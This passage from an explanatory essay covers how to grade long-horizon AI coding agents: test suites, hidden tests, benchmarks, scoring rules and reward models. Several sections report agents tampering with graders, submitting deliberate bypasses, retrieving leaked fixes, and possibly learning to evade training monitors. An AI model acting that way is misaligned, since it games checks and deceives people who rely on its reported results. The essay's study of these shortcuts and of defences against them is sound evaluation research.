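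On Pandoc, many techniques did better than no advice. Test-driven development, in which a programmer repeatedly writes a small failing test and then just enough code to pass it, did worse than no advice, as it had on Zstd. There were only 25 runs of each version, at a total cost of about $90,000, and Luu thinks the runs without advice may have been unlucky. Better tests may matter more on larger projects, but this experiment is too small to show that.

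The Zstd result may not carry over to other projects, because the format has a precise public standard and existing decoders were probably in the training data. About a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs at medium effort were still faulty, and a customer without hidden tests would have had trouble noticing. A test suite that accepts every correct program and half of the wrong ones does little harm when 99% of the programs are correct. But if only 10% are correct, as could easily happen on a project of several weeks, only about 18% of the programs that pass will be correct.

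### Ways to get a better suite

One remedy is to have a separate agent write the tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to engineering calculations. A coder and a tester both receive the specification but keep separate conversation histories. The tester can run a compiled version of the program but can't see the source code. It sends the coder written comments and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can approve the final version.

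This arrangement stops faulty code from influencing the tests, which was a serious problem in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. But two agents can still make the same mistake, even if they use different models. Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites written by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5's suite alone detected 54% of the mutants in this comparison, and all three together detected 59%. If the models' misses had been independent, the three suites would have detected about 82%. A second model therefore adds some protection, but far less than its separate score suggests.

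Separate auditors also have a mixed record. Luu asked one group of agents to audit their finished code, and 42 of them used an independent agent to do it. Those runs scored worse than the rest, though perhaps only because agents asked for help when their programs already had problems.

Writing the tests before the code also keeps the code's mistakes out of the tests, and it needs no second agent, but it is difficult to get agents to do it properly. *TDD inside the agent loop*, a small comparison on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, reports that agents often write the code first, or write so much of it that the next test passes immediately. In Luu's Zstd experiment, agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests as usual but often avoided the hard cases. Yossi Kreinin, who commented on Luu's draft, suggested that this happens because the difficult parts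 are harder to identify before the code exists.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), by researchers at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, proposes a sequence that deals with both difficulties. An independent verifier first designs tests from the specification alone, so they can't inherit errors from the code. It then studies the code and strengthens the suite with mutation analysis, property-based tests and fuzzing, which can concentrate on the code's difficult parts.

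None of this helps if every agent misreads the rule about the grace period. A librarian would notice that mistake within seconds if the list of tests included a readable line such as "A book five days late costs 1 euro". At half a minute per line, a person could check 679 tests in less than six hours, which is reasonable for a project of several weeks. The blog post *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026) argues that tests are "mere ceremony" without human engagement. This is nearly true for rules that only the customer knows, but it goes too far for a Zstd decoder, because a public standard settles the right answers and the agents' programs usually follow it.

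People are much worse at noticing what a list leaves out. "Two books, both 12 days late, appear in the overdue list" looks sensible. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review that classifies tests by how much they check, so a test that only confirms that `less` accepts an option doesn't count as evidence that the option works. The customer could then ask for a better test wherever no test checks a feature's effect.

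Mutation checks can find many of these gaps automatically, though they can't find a misreading. If a tool reversed the sort order of the overdue list, no test would fail, and the mutant would be the correct program. For `less`, a tool could have changed the stored value of one of the unused options. No test would have failed, and anyone who investigated would have found that the rest of the program never reads that value.

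Running these checks with a separate tool is safer than asking the agent to do them. Real mutation testing was rare in Luu's first experiment, even among agents that were told to do it. In TestSuiteBench, where agents were not told to, Claude Opus 5 tried to make mutants for only 33 of the 165 programs. It also helps to include mutants that each break a whole requirement, which an agent can write from the specification, as in TestSuiteBench, because a tool that swaps operators may never produce a program that reads only the first of several files.

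## Decide what the agent may see, and protect the grader

Once the library has a test suite it trusts, it has to decide how many of the tests the agent may run. An engineer building the loan system would run tests all day and fix whatever failed. An agent that sees no tests has to get several weeks of work right from the instructions alone, so the instructions have to spell out every detail the tests check. If it can see all the tests, it can fit its work to them. Zhao and colleagues found that agents pass nearly all the tests they can see even when their programs fail many hidden ones.

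The usual compromise is to provide visible tests for development and keep stricter hidden ones for grading. "Stricter" should mean harder cases, because a hidden test that adds a requirement recreates the mismatches described earlier. For the library's fines, the split could look like this:

```python
assert fine(5, False) == 40      # visible
assert fine(7, False) == 80      # hidden: same rule, new number
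assert fine(60, True) == 1000    # hidden: two rules together
```

All three answers follow from the library's written rules. A program that passes the first test and fails the second probably fits the visible example too closely. If it fails only the third, the more likely cause is that its features don't work together, as in the function that doubled the fine after applying the limit. The two kinds of hidden test are therefore worth reporting separately.

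Hidden tests also lose their value if the agent keeps receiving their results. Suppose an agent submits 20 versions of a program, each with a 90% chance of passing any given hidden test, and the customer keeps the version that passes the most of 100 tests. If the versions fail independently, the winner will score about 95% on average, although it is no better than the others. A customer who wants to report failures to the agent during a long project should keep a second set of hidden tests for the final decision.

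### Twenty projects and six kinds of check

*SWE-Marathon*, published in June 2026, shows how this works for large projects. Its 20 tasks include a C compiler, a spreadsheet program and a chat service like Slack. The task writers estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. Agents get between two and ten hours, and nobody tells them the limit.

The share of visible tests varies greatly between tasks. Agents can run at least 780 of the 896 tests for the compiler, but 6 of the 43 for a Zstd decoder. A few tasks have no visible tests because the instructions define the output so exactly that an agent can check its own work.

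The hidden graders use six kinds of check, and many tasks combine several:

| Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|
| A large test suite | About 3,600 tests of a new version of Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers |
| Comparison with an existing program | 68,186 responses from a Java programming tool |
| A speed limit, applied after the correctness checks | A calculation on a graphics chip in at most 10.4 milliseconds |
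| Replay of inputs the agent hasn't seen | 2,000 recorded requests to a blog |
| A search for forbidden shortcuts | A Zstd decoder that must work without the existing library |
| A model that uses the product in a browser | Signing up and posting messages in the chat service |

Before a task enters the benchmark, its instructions and checks must match on what counts as finished. A human-written reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. The developers then have leading agents try the task, typically three times, and read the logs to see whether the agent or the task caused each failure. They also run agents whose only job is to pass without doing the work. Using these agents, the developers found 12 ways around the graders and closed them before release. A person gives each task final approval.

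The researchers tested 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with five attempts at each task, or 1,300 attempts in all. No combination reached a 30% solve rate. In a talk about *SWE-Marathon*, lead author Rishi Desai said the best result was 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

Useful feedback can help an agent catch mistakes that its own checks miss. In one task, an agent had to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in browsers. It ran its own checks, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted its work. The official grader also included cases that a correct interpreter should reject, which the agent's checks had silently accepted. A visible test with one such case might have alerted the agent.

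### Shortcuts that agents tried

Agents sometimes tried to get past the grader instead of doing the work. To find out how often, the researchers had a language model read the log, the finished product and the grader's output for every attempt, and give the attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had taken at least one step towards a shortcut, and 0.85 or more meant the finished product contained a deliberate bypass.

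| Result | Attempts | Share of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempted a shortcut | 179 | 13.8% |
| The shortcut was present in the finished product | 132 | 10.2% |
| The grader accepted the product (undetected) | 0 | 0% |

Each row is a subset of the row above. Nearly three quarters of the agents that tried a shortcut left it in the product.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Desai's talk, GPT-5.5 solved 12% of the tasks when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. If a weaker grader had accepted all the bypasses, most of GPT-5.5's passes could have been false.

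The zero in the last row doesn't prove that undetected bypasses never happen. A bypass counts as undetected only if the grader misses it and the model reading the log notices it, so one that both miss doesn't appear in the table. The researchers therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. Even if the table includes every bypass, 132 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. In the 1,400 attempts reported in Desai's talk, agents tried a shortcut in 12.8% and submitted one in 9%, and again none succeeded.

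Long tasks make shortcuts more attractive because an agent has hours to study its environment, and cheating can take much less work than doing the task. The attempts that used shortcuts processed only 5% to 45% as much text as honest attempts at the same task.

### Keep the grader out of reach

The most basic defence is to grade the work on a machine the agent has never used. According to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, the company Datacurve switched to this method for its long coding tasks in June 2026. The announcement, *DeepSWE v1.1*, explains that the grader takes only the agent's committed code changes, applies them in a fresh environment and runs the tests there, so nothing else the agent altered on its own machine carries over.

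For a complete program, the grader should also rebuild the product from source with clean tools and the original tests. A build runs instructions that the agent may have written, so the build needs isolation too. According to Facebook Research's *Releases* page for the benchmark ProgramBench, the developers moved grading to clean environments in version 1.1.0, blocked internet access for the submissions' build scripts, and made the grader ignore flaky and otherwise unsuitable tests.

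Varied inputs make stored answers less useful. The library could generate new borrowers, dates and loans for each round of grading, and calculate the right fines with a short program that the agent never sees. It should test all the versions it wants to compare on the same new inputs, or one may score better just because its inputs were easier.

Blocking the internet prevents agents from finding a published solution, but it isn't enough. Six of the tasks in *SWE-Marathon* run offline, and every shortcut the audit found took place entirely on the agent's own machine. The graders therefore compare important files and tools with the originals, and some monitor which other programs the product contacts. *SWE-Marathon* describes these defences as tripwires, which a new kind of shortcut might avoid. They are meant to make cheating at least as much work as doing the task.

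Such defences can also reject honest work. For example, a check for copied code might flag a program that resembles an older one because both follow the same standard. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a good way to look for both kinds of error. For nearly half of its 100 tasks, the grader has to judge a set of control solutions correctly. Some solve the task in an unusual way, some are lazy, and some are written to trick the grader. The library could keep a similar collection and test the grader on it after every change.

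Pigott also withholds 76 of the tasks altogether, so that later models can't train on them. The owner of a single library system can't withhold the whole task, but can keep the hidden tests out of the project's repository and any conversation with the agent.

### Watch how the agent works

A grader that checks only the finished code can't distinguish a bug fix the agent worked out from one it found online. This matters a great deal in training, because a model rewarded for fixes it found learns to search for answers instead of solving problems. It may not matter to a customer if the fix is correct and legal to use.

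The Qwen team measured this in *The Verification Horizon*, after removing several sources of leaked answers from its training tasks. On average, its model passed 60% of the time. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the grading code passed only 41% of the time, so tampering no longer seemed to help, although agents may have tried it more often on tasks they were failing. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time. They made up only 4.3% of all attempts, but training would have rewarded them and made them more common.

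The team therefore added a monitor to the training process, alongside the quality judge that filters out badly tested tasks. It works like this:

1. The monitor records the agent's commands, the files it opens and edits, its internet access and its final code.
2. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original fix.
3. If the record matches a high-risk pattern, the agent receives less reward, even if the tests pass.
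4. After each stage of training, another agent reads a sample of attempts and looks for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring ones to the list.

The team then compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
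| Passed without one (clean) | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks honestly. The difference grew during training. Late in the run without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply while the overall pass rate could still rise.

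This is strong evidence that the monitor changed the model's behaviour, but the exact figures are less certain. The same monitor identified shortcuts in training and in the final measurement, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass. The model may also have learned to avoid the listed patterns while still taking other shortcuts. *SWE-Marathon* cites earlier work in which this kind of inspection became less reliable once models were trained against it. Human reviewers could estimate how many shortcuts the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the clean passes.

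A customer can use the same idea without any training. The log of a project that takes weeks is too long for a person to read, but a model can pick out suspicious passages for a person to check. This works only if the agent can't edit the log.

### How long a grader stays useful

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed grader can remain effective as models improve. It argues that a grader only approximates what people want. People often can't state all their expectations until they see a program that violates one. For example, the library may not think to restrict who can read loan histories until a volunteer opens a neighbour's. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, even when the grader is mistaken, and a stronger model finds more of the grader's mistakes.

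The team wants a grader to be scalable, faithful to what people want, and robust against being fooled. On this view, a test suite can become less robust as models improve, even if nobody changes it.

A grader can also stop being useful because the tasks have become too easy. If a model passes a task 95% of the time, all eight attempts in a training group will pass about two thirds of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. SWE-Marathon's best result was below 30% in June 2026. By late November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) listed scores of 73.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol on a revised version of the benchmark.

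The Qwen team supports its argument with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program does what it should. This rules out a perfect universal grader, but it doesn't show that a particular grader must get worse over time. The claim that training always widens the gap also seems too strong, since mistakes that the tests missed did not become more common in Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises. The Qwen team's own run without a monitor is better evidence for its claim, probably because those agents had many more opportunities to cheat.

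The argument is also weaker for a customer who wants to accept or reject one program. In the earlier example, 20% of attempts were right and the suite accepted 10% of the wrong ones, so about 71% of the passes were right. Now suppose a better model gets 80% of its attempts right, but its mistakes are so plausible that the suite accepts 30% of them. About 93% of the passes are now right. A pass on a fixed suite can therefore become more trustworthy as models improve, provided that they get better at the work and not just at passing that suite.

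An obvious reply to the Qwen team is that people can repair their graders. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before dropping it, but developers of newer benchmarks have often responded to problems faster. ProgramBench, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have all been revised, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the second version of a benchmark with up to 20 hours per task. Developers also keep releasing harder tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026), the best of nine models solved only 18.5% of 69 projects in which an agent has to keep extending its own code.

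Stronger models can also help with the repairs. Agents helped find the 12 holes in SWE-Marathon's graders, and in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro they found 200 broken tasks. The Qwen team has some evidence that newer models make better graders. It asked models to inspect up to four versions of a program and pick the best. Qwen 3.7 Plus chose the version with the highest test score 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 70.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. But the team judged these choices by existing test suites, so the results don't show whether the models notice faults that tests miss.

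At first, these graders often read the code without running it, and some fixed the program before grading it. Better instructions raised one Qwen model's success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

The reply is convincing, but it doesn't really contradict the Qwen team, which recommends that developers keep improving the grader along with the model. It is still unclear whether repairs can keep up with the models. SWE-Marathon has blocked every known bypass, which is encouraging, but developers can repair only the faults that somebody has found, and the published audit only covers models up to Claude Opus 4.8.

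Repairs also make scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26% of SWE-Marathon's tasks in the results Desai presented in his talk and 40% in a July test reported on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, both times in Claude Code. For the July test, Kimi K3's developers had adapted the tasks that need a graphics chip, including their speed limits, to different hardware. This change, a different effort setting or chance could explain part of the increase. A customer who repairs a hidden test halfway through a project should therefore run the new suite on earlier versions of the software as well, because a higher score may otherwise mean only that the tests have become easier.

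## Turn thousands of test results into one score

Comparing two versions of the library system, or training a model on its attempts, requires turning a long list of passes and failures into one number. There are four common rules for doing this. The strictest gives a 1 if every test passes and a 0 otherwise, as SWE-bench does. A second reports the share of tests that pass. A threshold rule accepts any program that passes more than a fixed share of the tests, often 95%. A milestone rule awards points for finished parts of the job, and the grader's author decides how many points each part is worth.

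The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose the library has 1,000 hidden tests, four scenarios that serve as milestones, and three candidate programs with one fault each. Finding a book earns 1 point, registering a borrower earns 1, lending a book and taking it back earns 6, and charging a late fine earns 2.

| Fault | Tests passed | Every test | Share | At least 95% | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
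| Scanning a returned book does nothing | 960 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Dates appear in the wrong format | 920 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One rare error message has a typo | 999 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 | 1.0 |

A library can't use a program that doesn't process returns, but under two of the four rules that program scores higher than the one with the odd dates, because only 40 tests involve returns while 80 happen to show a date. The strict rule gives a zero for a typo as well as for a failure to process returns. Scoring by milestones ranks the program without returns last, but gives full marks to the one with the wrong dates because no scenario checks them.

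### ProgramBench under three rules

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) sets agents a task much like MirrorCode's, with 200 programs and no visible tests. Again the agent can run the original program but not read it, and it may write the replacement in any language. The originals range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635, and include SQLite, FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

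Another agent writes the hidden tests using what Yang and colleagues call agent-driven fuzzing. It runs the original program on varied inputs and records the outputs as the right answers. It keeps measuring line coverage and writes more tests for code that no test has reached. A checking tool flags weak tests, such as those that only confirm the program exited normally, and the agent revises them. Finally, the pipeline discards any test that the original doesn't pass consistently or that a dummy program passes.

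This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own suites, but many of those suites weren't meant to test the whole program. On twelve projects with dedicated end-to-end or integration suites, the generated tests covered slightly less than the developers' tests, 62% compared with 66%. For FFmpeg they covered 47%, so even a perfect score would leave more than half of the original's code untested.

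Yang and colleagues count a program as solved only if it passes every test. In the first round, published in May 2026, none of the nine models solved any of the 200 programs, so the researchers also reported the share of programs on which each model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 3.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 2.5%, while six of the nine models scored zero.

The score of zero on ProgramBench lasted less than a week. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at two effort settings, choosing C at one and Python at the other. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, the program was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters. Claude Opus 4.7 had failed 19 tests on the same program because of two small bugs, one of them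 a case-sensitive comparison of colour names. BestHub also reports that GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 26 programs.

By September the strict score had risen further. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 7.00% for that model, or 14 of 200 programs, which placed it third among 66 models. This score almost certainly uses the strict rule, since GPT-5.5 had already reached 13% under the looser one.

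Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the average share of tests instead. After a first session the model's programs passed 83% of the hidden tests. The agent then continued from its own code in four further sessions, each with an empty memory, and reached 93%. These are the latest figures under each rule:

| Rule | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every test passes | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 7% of programs |
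| At least 95% of tests pass | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 13% of programs |
| Average share of tests | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 93% of tests |

The models and test conditions differ, so the rows can't be compared exactly. But a reader might conclude from the first row alone that agents can almost never rebuild a program, and from the last row alone that they can nearly rebuild any program.

### Failed tests are not separate faults

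Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is useful only for comparing models and doesn't reliably track how much of a program works. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from gomplate, a ProgramBench program that fills in text templates. An agent using GPT-5.5 read the full list of the program's function groups near the start and never went back to it. Its finished program lacked six of the groups, and 126 tests failed. An agent using a smaller Qwen model wrote one function, `Seq`, with the wrong input and output types, and 25 of that function's 43 tests failed. Adding the missing groups would take a lot of new code, while correcting the types might take a few minutes.

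A threshold has the same problem, and it also allows more failures in larger suites. Under the 95% rule, a program with the median 770 tests may fail 38 of them. The largest suite in ProgramBench has 14,645 tests, so a program could fail 732 and still meet the threshold. In any suite of more than about 2,500 tests, a program could lack all six of gomplate's missing groups and still meet it.

Repeated tests also distort a share. If an agent writes ten nearly identical tests of the catalogue search, a working search earns ten times the credit. Duplicates don't affect the strict rule, because they test behaviour it already requires. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks built on the same idea, adds checks for duplicated tests, fairness and ways to cheat.

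To interpret the share of tests a program passes, readers also need to know what share a useless program would pass. In the JavaScript suite described earlier, a program that did nothing passed about 79% of the cases. Before the final filter, a trivially wrong program passed 3.7% of ProgramBench's tests on average, and it would have passed 18.5% without the tool that flags weak checks.

The library could avoid the worst of these errors by dividing the tests into two lists. The first covers lending, returns, fines and the privacy of loan histories, and the program must pass every test on it. The second holds all the other tests, and the program's score is the share of those it passes. Deciding in advance which behaviours belong on the first list is more work for the customer than choosing a percentage, but a program that fails a returns test can then no longer make up for it by passing search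 tests.

### Perfect code can fail a perfect-score rule

A strict rule treats every failed test as a fault in the program, but flaky tests sometimes fail on correct code. The chances of passing each test multiply, as in Dijkstra's calculation, so if each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, correct code passes all of them only about 37% of the time and otherwise scores zero. At the same failure rate, the chance of passing is 46% with ProgramBench's median of 770 tests and less than one in a million with its largest suite. For correct code to pass 1,000 tests 99% of the time, each test could fail at random only about once in 100,000 runs. Under the share rule, tests that fail at random once in 1,000 runs would lower a correct program's score by a tenth of a percentage point on average.

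When Anthropic ran ProgramBench's 200 original programs through the hidden tests, 34 scored below 90%, which it attributed to flaky tests. The test pipeline had already discarded tests that the original didn't pass consistently, so some of the failures may come from differences between the machines. Even an exact copy of one of those 34 programs would have had little chance of counting as solved under the strict rule. Anthropic excluded the 34 and, for the other 166, counted only the tests that the original passed.

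Running the suite on a correct program in advance lets you remove the flakiest tests, but not those that rarely fail at random. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 2% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. Repeating failed tests at grading time takes less computing time than finding these tests in advance. If a test counts as failed only after three failures in a row, correct code fails such a test about once in a billion gradings, and fails at least one test in a suite of 1,000 about once in a million. This works only if the failures are independent. An overloaded machine that caused the first failure may well cause the next two, so the repeats should run on a different machine.

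Retrying failed tests also makes some real bugs harder to catch. Suppose the library system loses a loan half the time when two librarians scan books at the same moment. If it gets three tries and needs only one success, it passes that test seven times out of eight. The grader needs to run tests of simultaneous actions, power cuts and similar events many times and require every run to pass.

### When almost every attempt fails

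In training, the strict rule has a further cost. In the method described at the start, a model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences between the results. If an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

So in about 92% of the groups, all eight attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Groups would need 69 attempts each for half of them to contain a success. The problem is worse for projects with many parts if every part has to pass. Multi-step SWE, for example, counts a project as solved only if every step passes.

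The share of tests passed nearly always differs between attempts, so almost every group of attempts provides some signal. Vetto lists this as an advantage of rebuilding programs, because thousands of automatic checks provide "dense, behavior-driven reward". The model can learn that an attempt that passed 71% of the tests was better than one that passed 64%, long before any attempt reaches 100%.

Milestones offer a more deliberate version of the same thing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided each of 46 long tasks into graded subtasks. The agent works through a command line, and the tasks include repairing broken data-processing programs, reproducing experiments and playing games. If subtask *k* has weight *w*ₖ and the agent's result on it is *r*ₖ, between 0 and 1, the score is

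*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Some subtasks are all-or-nothing, such as whether a service responds. Others allow partial credit, such as how close a reproduced measurement comes to the original. With the library's weights of 1, 1, 6 and 2, a program that gets half of the fine cases right and everything else fully right would score (1 + 1 + 6 + 2 × 0.5)/10, or 0.9.

The grader checks the files and programs the agent leaves behind, so an agent that completes a subtask in an unusual way normally still gets the points. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, and simple visible tests add little.

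Li and colleagues report these results from October 2026 for 17 models, with one attempt per task:

| Result | Attempts | Share of 782 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |
| Between 0.05 and 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

Grok 4.5 did best, with 28.3% of the tasks at 0.95 or more and 19.6% at a perfect 1.0. Ten of the 17 models had no perfect scores, so the strict rule, which counts only perfect scores, couldn't rank them against each other. One of the ten, Kimi K2.6, didn't reach 0.95 on any task, but it had five scores between 0.75 and 0.95 and an average of 0.25. All the models together had 90 such near-misses, almost twice as many as passes.

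Li and colleagues take the near-misses as evidence that agents often fail at the last few steps. That is probably true of many near-misses, but a score of 0.9 isn't enough to show it. The subtasks have equal weights by default, so an agent that completes nine of ten and misses the one the task was about would also get 0.9. The average attempt lasted 88.9 minutes with a limit of 90, so many scores probably reflect how far the agent got before it was stopped. An agent that would have finished an hour later can get the same score as one that was stuck.

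### A learned score beside the tests

Milestones take work to write for every task. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to provide the finer signal instead. Such a model is called a reward model. It reads the record of an entire attempt and answers YES if it thinks the attempt solved the task and NO if it doesn't. The score is the probability it gives to YES, relative to the two answers together:

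*r* = *p*(YES) / [*p*(YES) + *p*(NO)]

Two attempts that both fail the tests can then get 0.4 and 0.1, and training can favour the better one. When Shum and colleagues added this score to the test results in training, the model solved 3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than one trained on test results alone. The reward model also raised the solve rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%, without further training of that model, by choosing the best of 32 attempts.

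A reward model's skill at picking the best attempt turned out to be a poor predictor of how well it worked in training. The researchers compared two early reward models that picked the best attempt about equally well, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with one led to steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed. To pick well, a reward model only has to give a correct attempt the highest score, but training uses every score, including those of failed attempts.

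Shum and colleagues found that the two models differed on two measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a model scores a random right attempt higher than a random wrong one, and it differed by 0.095. The second is calibration. About 90% of the attempts that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.9 are right. The model that led to steady training was three times better calibrated than the one that led to the collapse. Anyone who adds a learned score to a grader should therefore check it on a large set of attempts with known results, including many wrong ones.

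Calibration takes a lot of data. A version trained on only 500 attempts was about seven times worse calibrated than one trained on 100,000. The labels for those attempts came from the tests that accompany each task, so the reward model can repeat the tests' mistakes. Its evaluation used small bug fixes, and it is unclear whether the gain of 3 points would carry over to a project of several weeks, whose record may be far too long for such a model to process at once.

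### What partial credit can teach

Partial credit can lead training towards work that never gets finished. Suppose an agent can build the library system in two ways. If it writes separate code for every screen, the program always passes 85% of the tests but never all of them. If it first designs a shared record of loans, the program passes everything one time in five, and 60% of the tests otherwise. These are the average rewards:

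| Rule | Separate code | Shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Every test passes | 0 | 0.20 |
| Share of tests | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Half for the share, half for a perfect score | 0.425 | 0.44 |

Training on the share of tests passed would make the model drop the only approach that ever works. The numbers are invented, but in *SpecBench* a lookup table replaced a real C compiler for the same reason: it passed more tests.

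A bonus for a perfect score, as in the last row, can correct this once the model occasionally succeeds. When the model succeeds in 1% of attempts or fewer, the bonus almost never applies, so the share of tests passed determines nearly all of the score. A developer could raise the bonus as the model improves, or give the model easier projects first.

Partial credit can also cause a model to be trained on noise. Many training methods divide each attempt's difference from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, so that easy and hard tasks have a similar influence. If eight flawless programs are each run on 1,000 slightly flaky tests, they might score between 0.997 and 1. After the division, these random differences are as large as the differences between good and bad programs in another group. Rounding the scores, or skipping groups with nearly equal scores, prevents most of this.

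### What one attempt costs

A single attempt at a large project costs enough to influence the choice of scoring rule. On ProgramBench, the average attempt cost $3.81 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $27.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse. One pass through the 200 programs cost about $760 with Opus and $5,400 with Sonnet. Attempts were limited to six hours, but agents stopped on their own in 98.1% of them. Later sessions in Anthropic's test eliminated more than half of the remaining failures, which suggests that the agents often stopped too early.

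An attempt on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench cost between about $3.60 and $26. Failed attempts cost money too, so the cost per success is more informative. Grok 4.5 cost $10.95 per attempt and about $39 per result of 0.95 or better. GPT-5.5 cost about $140 per result at that level. GPT-5.4, the most expensive model per attempt, reached that score only once in 46 tasks, so its one success cost about $1,200.

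Training multiplies these amounts. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, it takes about 104 attempts on average to get one group that contains a success. That costs about $1,100 at $11 per attempt, or about $270,000 at $2,600 per attempt, the cost of the 19-day MirrorCode attempt. These are list prices. A company that runs its own model pays less, but it can't reduce the time as easily. A developer who waited for a 19-day attempt to finish before each adjustment of the model could make only 19 adjustments a year, even with unlimited computers.

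Grading also takes time. At one second per test, ProgramBench's median suite takes 13 minutes on one machine and the largest takes four hours. Tests can run on many machines at once, so grading is usually a small part of an evaluation's total time, but repeated tests and long end-to-end scenarios make grading slower.

Grading copies of the unfinished program along the way gets more information out of each expensive attempt. Anthropic did this on ProgramBench, which let it compare how quickly different arrangements of agents progressed. A team of five agents was 2.2 times faster than a single agent at reaching an average of 60% of tests passed.

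The library could save a copy of the code every few hours, grade it on a separate machine without telling the agent the result, and stop an attempt that has made no progress for days. It shouldn't stop an attempt the first time the score drops. If an agent replaces the separate code for every screen with a shared record of loans, the software may fail most of the tests for an afternoon, even if that change eventually lets it pass them all.

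## What reviewers reject after the tests pass

Suppose two agents finish the library system and both programs pass every hidden test. In program A, every screen and message that mentions a fine calls the same function. In program B, the agent wrote the rule out again wherever it needed it, eleven times in all. Here are two of those places:

```python
# Program A
def desk_screen(loan):
    return "Fine: " + euros(fine(loan.days_late))

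def reminder_email(loan):
    return "You owe " + euros(fine(loan.days_late))

# Program B
def desk_screen(loan):
    return "Fine: " + euros(min(20 * max(0, loan.days_late - 3), 1000))

def reminder_email(loan):
    return "You owe " + euros(min(20 * max(0, loan.days_late - 3), 1000))
```

Both programs produce the same text for every loan, so no test of their output can distinguish them. A year later the library raises the fine to 30 cents a day. A developer changes one number in program A but has to find all eleven copies in program B. If the developer misses the copy in the email, a borrower whose book is five days late reads that the fine is 40 cents and then pays 60 at the desk.

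Maintainability is how easily later developers or agents can understand and change the code. Tests check what a program does today, so code can pass them and still be hard to maintain. Lattner's complaint about parts of the C compiler that Claude wrote concerned maintainability. Open-source maintainers judge maintainability whenever they decide whether to merge a change, so showing them changes that passed the tests is one way to find out what the tests miss.

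### Four maintainers and 296 changes

For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. In the main analysis, METR used changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted every change that had failed them as rejected.

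The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and nobody told them who had written a change. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave a main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. The researchers also removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to expect new tests with a change, both of which favored the agents.

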